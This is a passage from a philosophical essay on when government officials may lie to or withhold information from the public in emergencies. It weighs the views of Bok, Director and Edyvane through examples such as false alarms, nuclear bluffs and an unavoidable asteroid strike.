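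Even if Eggleston is right, secret exceptions are of little use to officials. The surgeon acts alone, but an official who lies to a whole country needs press officers, scientists and other agencies to repeat the lie or stay silent. The CIA's fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan became public within months. Outsiders also need to check an official's confidence in the five premises, and secrecy prevents them from doing so.

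Singer's own example of a useful simplification is much less secretive. He thinks it may be best to recommend giving 10 per cent of one's income to the poor, because a higher figure might put people off. But he would tell anyone who questioned the figure that giving more would do more good. An official could likewise give simple advice and answer truthfully when people ask for details.

### Being known and being accepted

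Bok proposes a three-step test for anyone thinking of lying for a good purpose. They should look for honest alternatives, then set out the moral reasons for and against the lie, then ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons. Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* that the last step is needed because liars convince themselves too easily of excuses that the people they lie to hardly ever accept. The would-be liar should therefore consult people with different outlooks or, if that is impossible, try to imagine their answers.

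Bok asks for open debate and agreement in advance for regular practices of deception. One of her examples is using unmarked police cars to catch speeding drivers. Edyvane (2015), in *The Ethics of Democratic Deceit*, objects that agreement in advance cannot work for emergency lies, because people who had authorised them would stop trusting the government in emergencies.

The models show that Edyvane's objection does not always hold. People who had authorised false alarms in only a quarter of mild emergencies would still have good reason to act on warnings. The objection does apply to a vague permission to lie when necessary, because people could not be sure that most warnings were true.

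People can know about a practice and respond to it without finding it acceptable. If officials follow a known rule of raising false alarms in half of mild emergencies, and precautions protect only those who take them, people comply but gain nothing from the rule, so they have no reason to agree to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant held that a political principle is wrong if it is incompatible with publicity, but not that every principle compatible with publicity is right. A ruler with irresistible power can publicly threaten rebels with death, and the threat still works because of the ruler's power, not because people approve of it. An official who is the public's only source of information has a similar but weaker advantage.

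People can also approve of a practice that would fail if they knew every detail. Police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but citizens can openly agree that police may keep such dates secret. If precautions protect others and orders are too expensive to enforce, a reasonable public might likewise agree to a fixed rate of false alarms. Its members would gain 1/3 on average, though anyone who stood to lose would still have grounds to complain.

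### Conditions for an official lie

Director starts from the ordinary view that lying to a friend is wrong but sometimes permissible, then sets a higher standard for governments. They have more power over people than friends do, know less about them and deserve less trust. An official may lie only with a justified, high degree of confidence that:

- the potential harm to the public is very high;
- the net benefit of the lie is high enough;
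- the lie would prevent the harm;
- the lie would be substantially more effective than any permissible method that does not involve lying.

Director presents these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a lie to be justified. He thinks officials can often meet the first but will rarely meet the others.

A nuclear bluff might be both workable and justified. In the 1960s Denis Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, publicly supported nuclear deterrence, but he later said he would not have ordered a retaliation that killed 20 million Russians. Edyvane considers this deception justified, not merely excusable, because Britain's safety seemed to depend on it. He thinks voters should want politicians who are capable of deceiving them but profoundly reluctant to do it. Healey had to mislead the British public because the Soviet government could hear whatever he told the public. Officials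 warning of a flood or an epidemic have no such enemy to deceive.

Unlike Bok, Director does not require people to consent in advance. He argues that a government that had lost its citizens' trust could never get their permission to lie, and should still be able to help them in a dire emergency. But such a government is the least likely to have its lies believed. Bok's test also protects better against self-serving mistakes, because it makes officials consider how other people would judge their reasons.

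### When the truth cannot help anyone

Suppose astronomers tell a government that an asteroid will destroy the country in a week and that nobody can deflect it or escape. Officials can announce this, say nothing or, if rumours spread, deny it. They won't need the public's trust in a later emergency, so protecting their credibility is no reason to be honest. Telling the truth would terrify people without saving anyone. Someone who judges only by total happiness might well favour secrecy.

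However, information that can't save lives may still be useful. If people would have chosen to go home to their families, settle a quarrel, pray or stop going to work, silence damages them in Sobel's sense. Bok says an official who withholds what citizens have every right to know is as deceptive as a doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis. The government might also be wrong that nothing can be done. If there is one chance in a thousand that open discussion would lead to a way of saving a million people, secrecy leads to 1,000 more deaths on average.

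Silence and denial would leave most people with nearly the same belief, since hardly anyone expects an asteroid. If deception is wrong only because of the false beliefs it leaves, the two are almost equally bad. Director cites the philosopher Jennifer Saul, who argues that misleading people is morally no different from lying to them, and Alan Strudler, who argues that a lie invites more trust than a mere implication. Strudler's distinction matters here because someone who asks whether to fly home to see their children may trust an official who says there is no danger and stay away, whereas if they got no answer they could still decide to go.

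A government could announce in advance that it will never comment on threats that nobody can do anything about. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists because either answer would reveal a secret. For the asteroid, the policy would work only if officials also refused to comment on false rumours, because if they normally denied those, their silence about a true one would show that it was true.

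Citizens could debate such a rule before any asteroid appeared. Some would accept it, just as some patients prefer not to hear how long they have to live, and others would strongly object. If silence would keep people about as calm as a denial would, Director's fourth condition rules out the denial. Silence would be easier to defend if people had agreed to the rule. Without that agreement, officials would be deciding for millions of people how they spent their last week.
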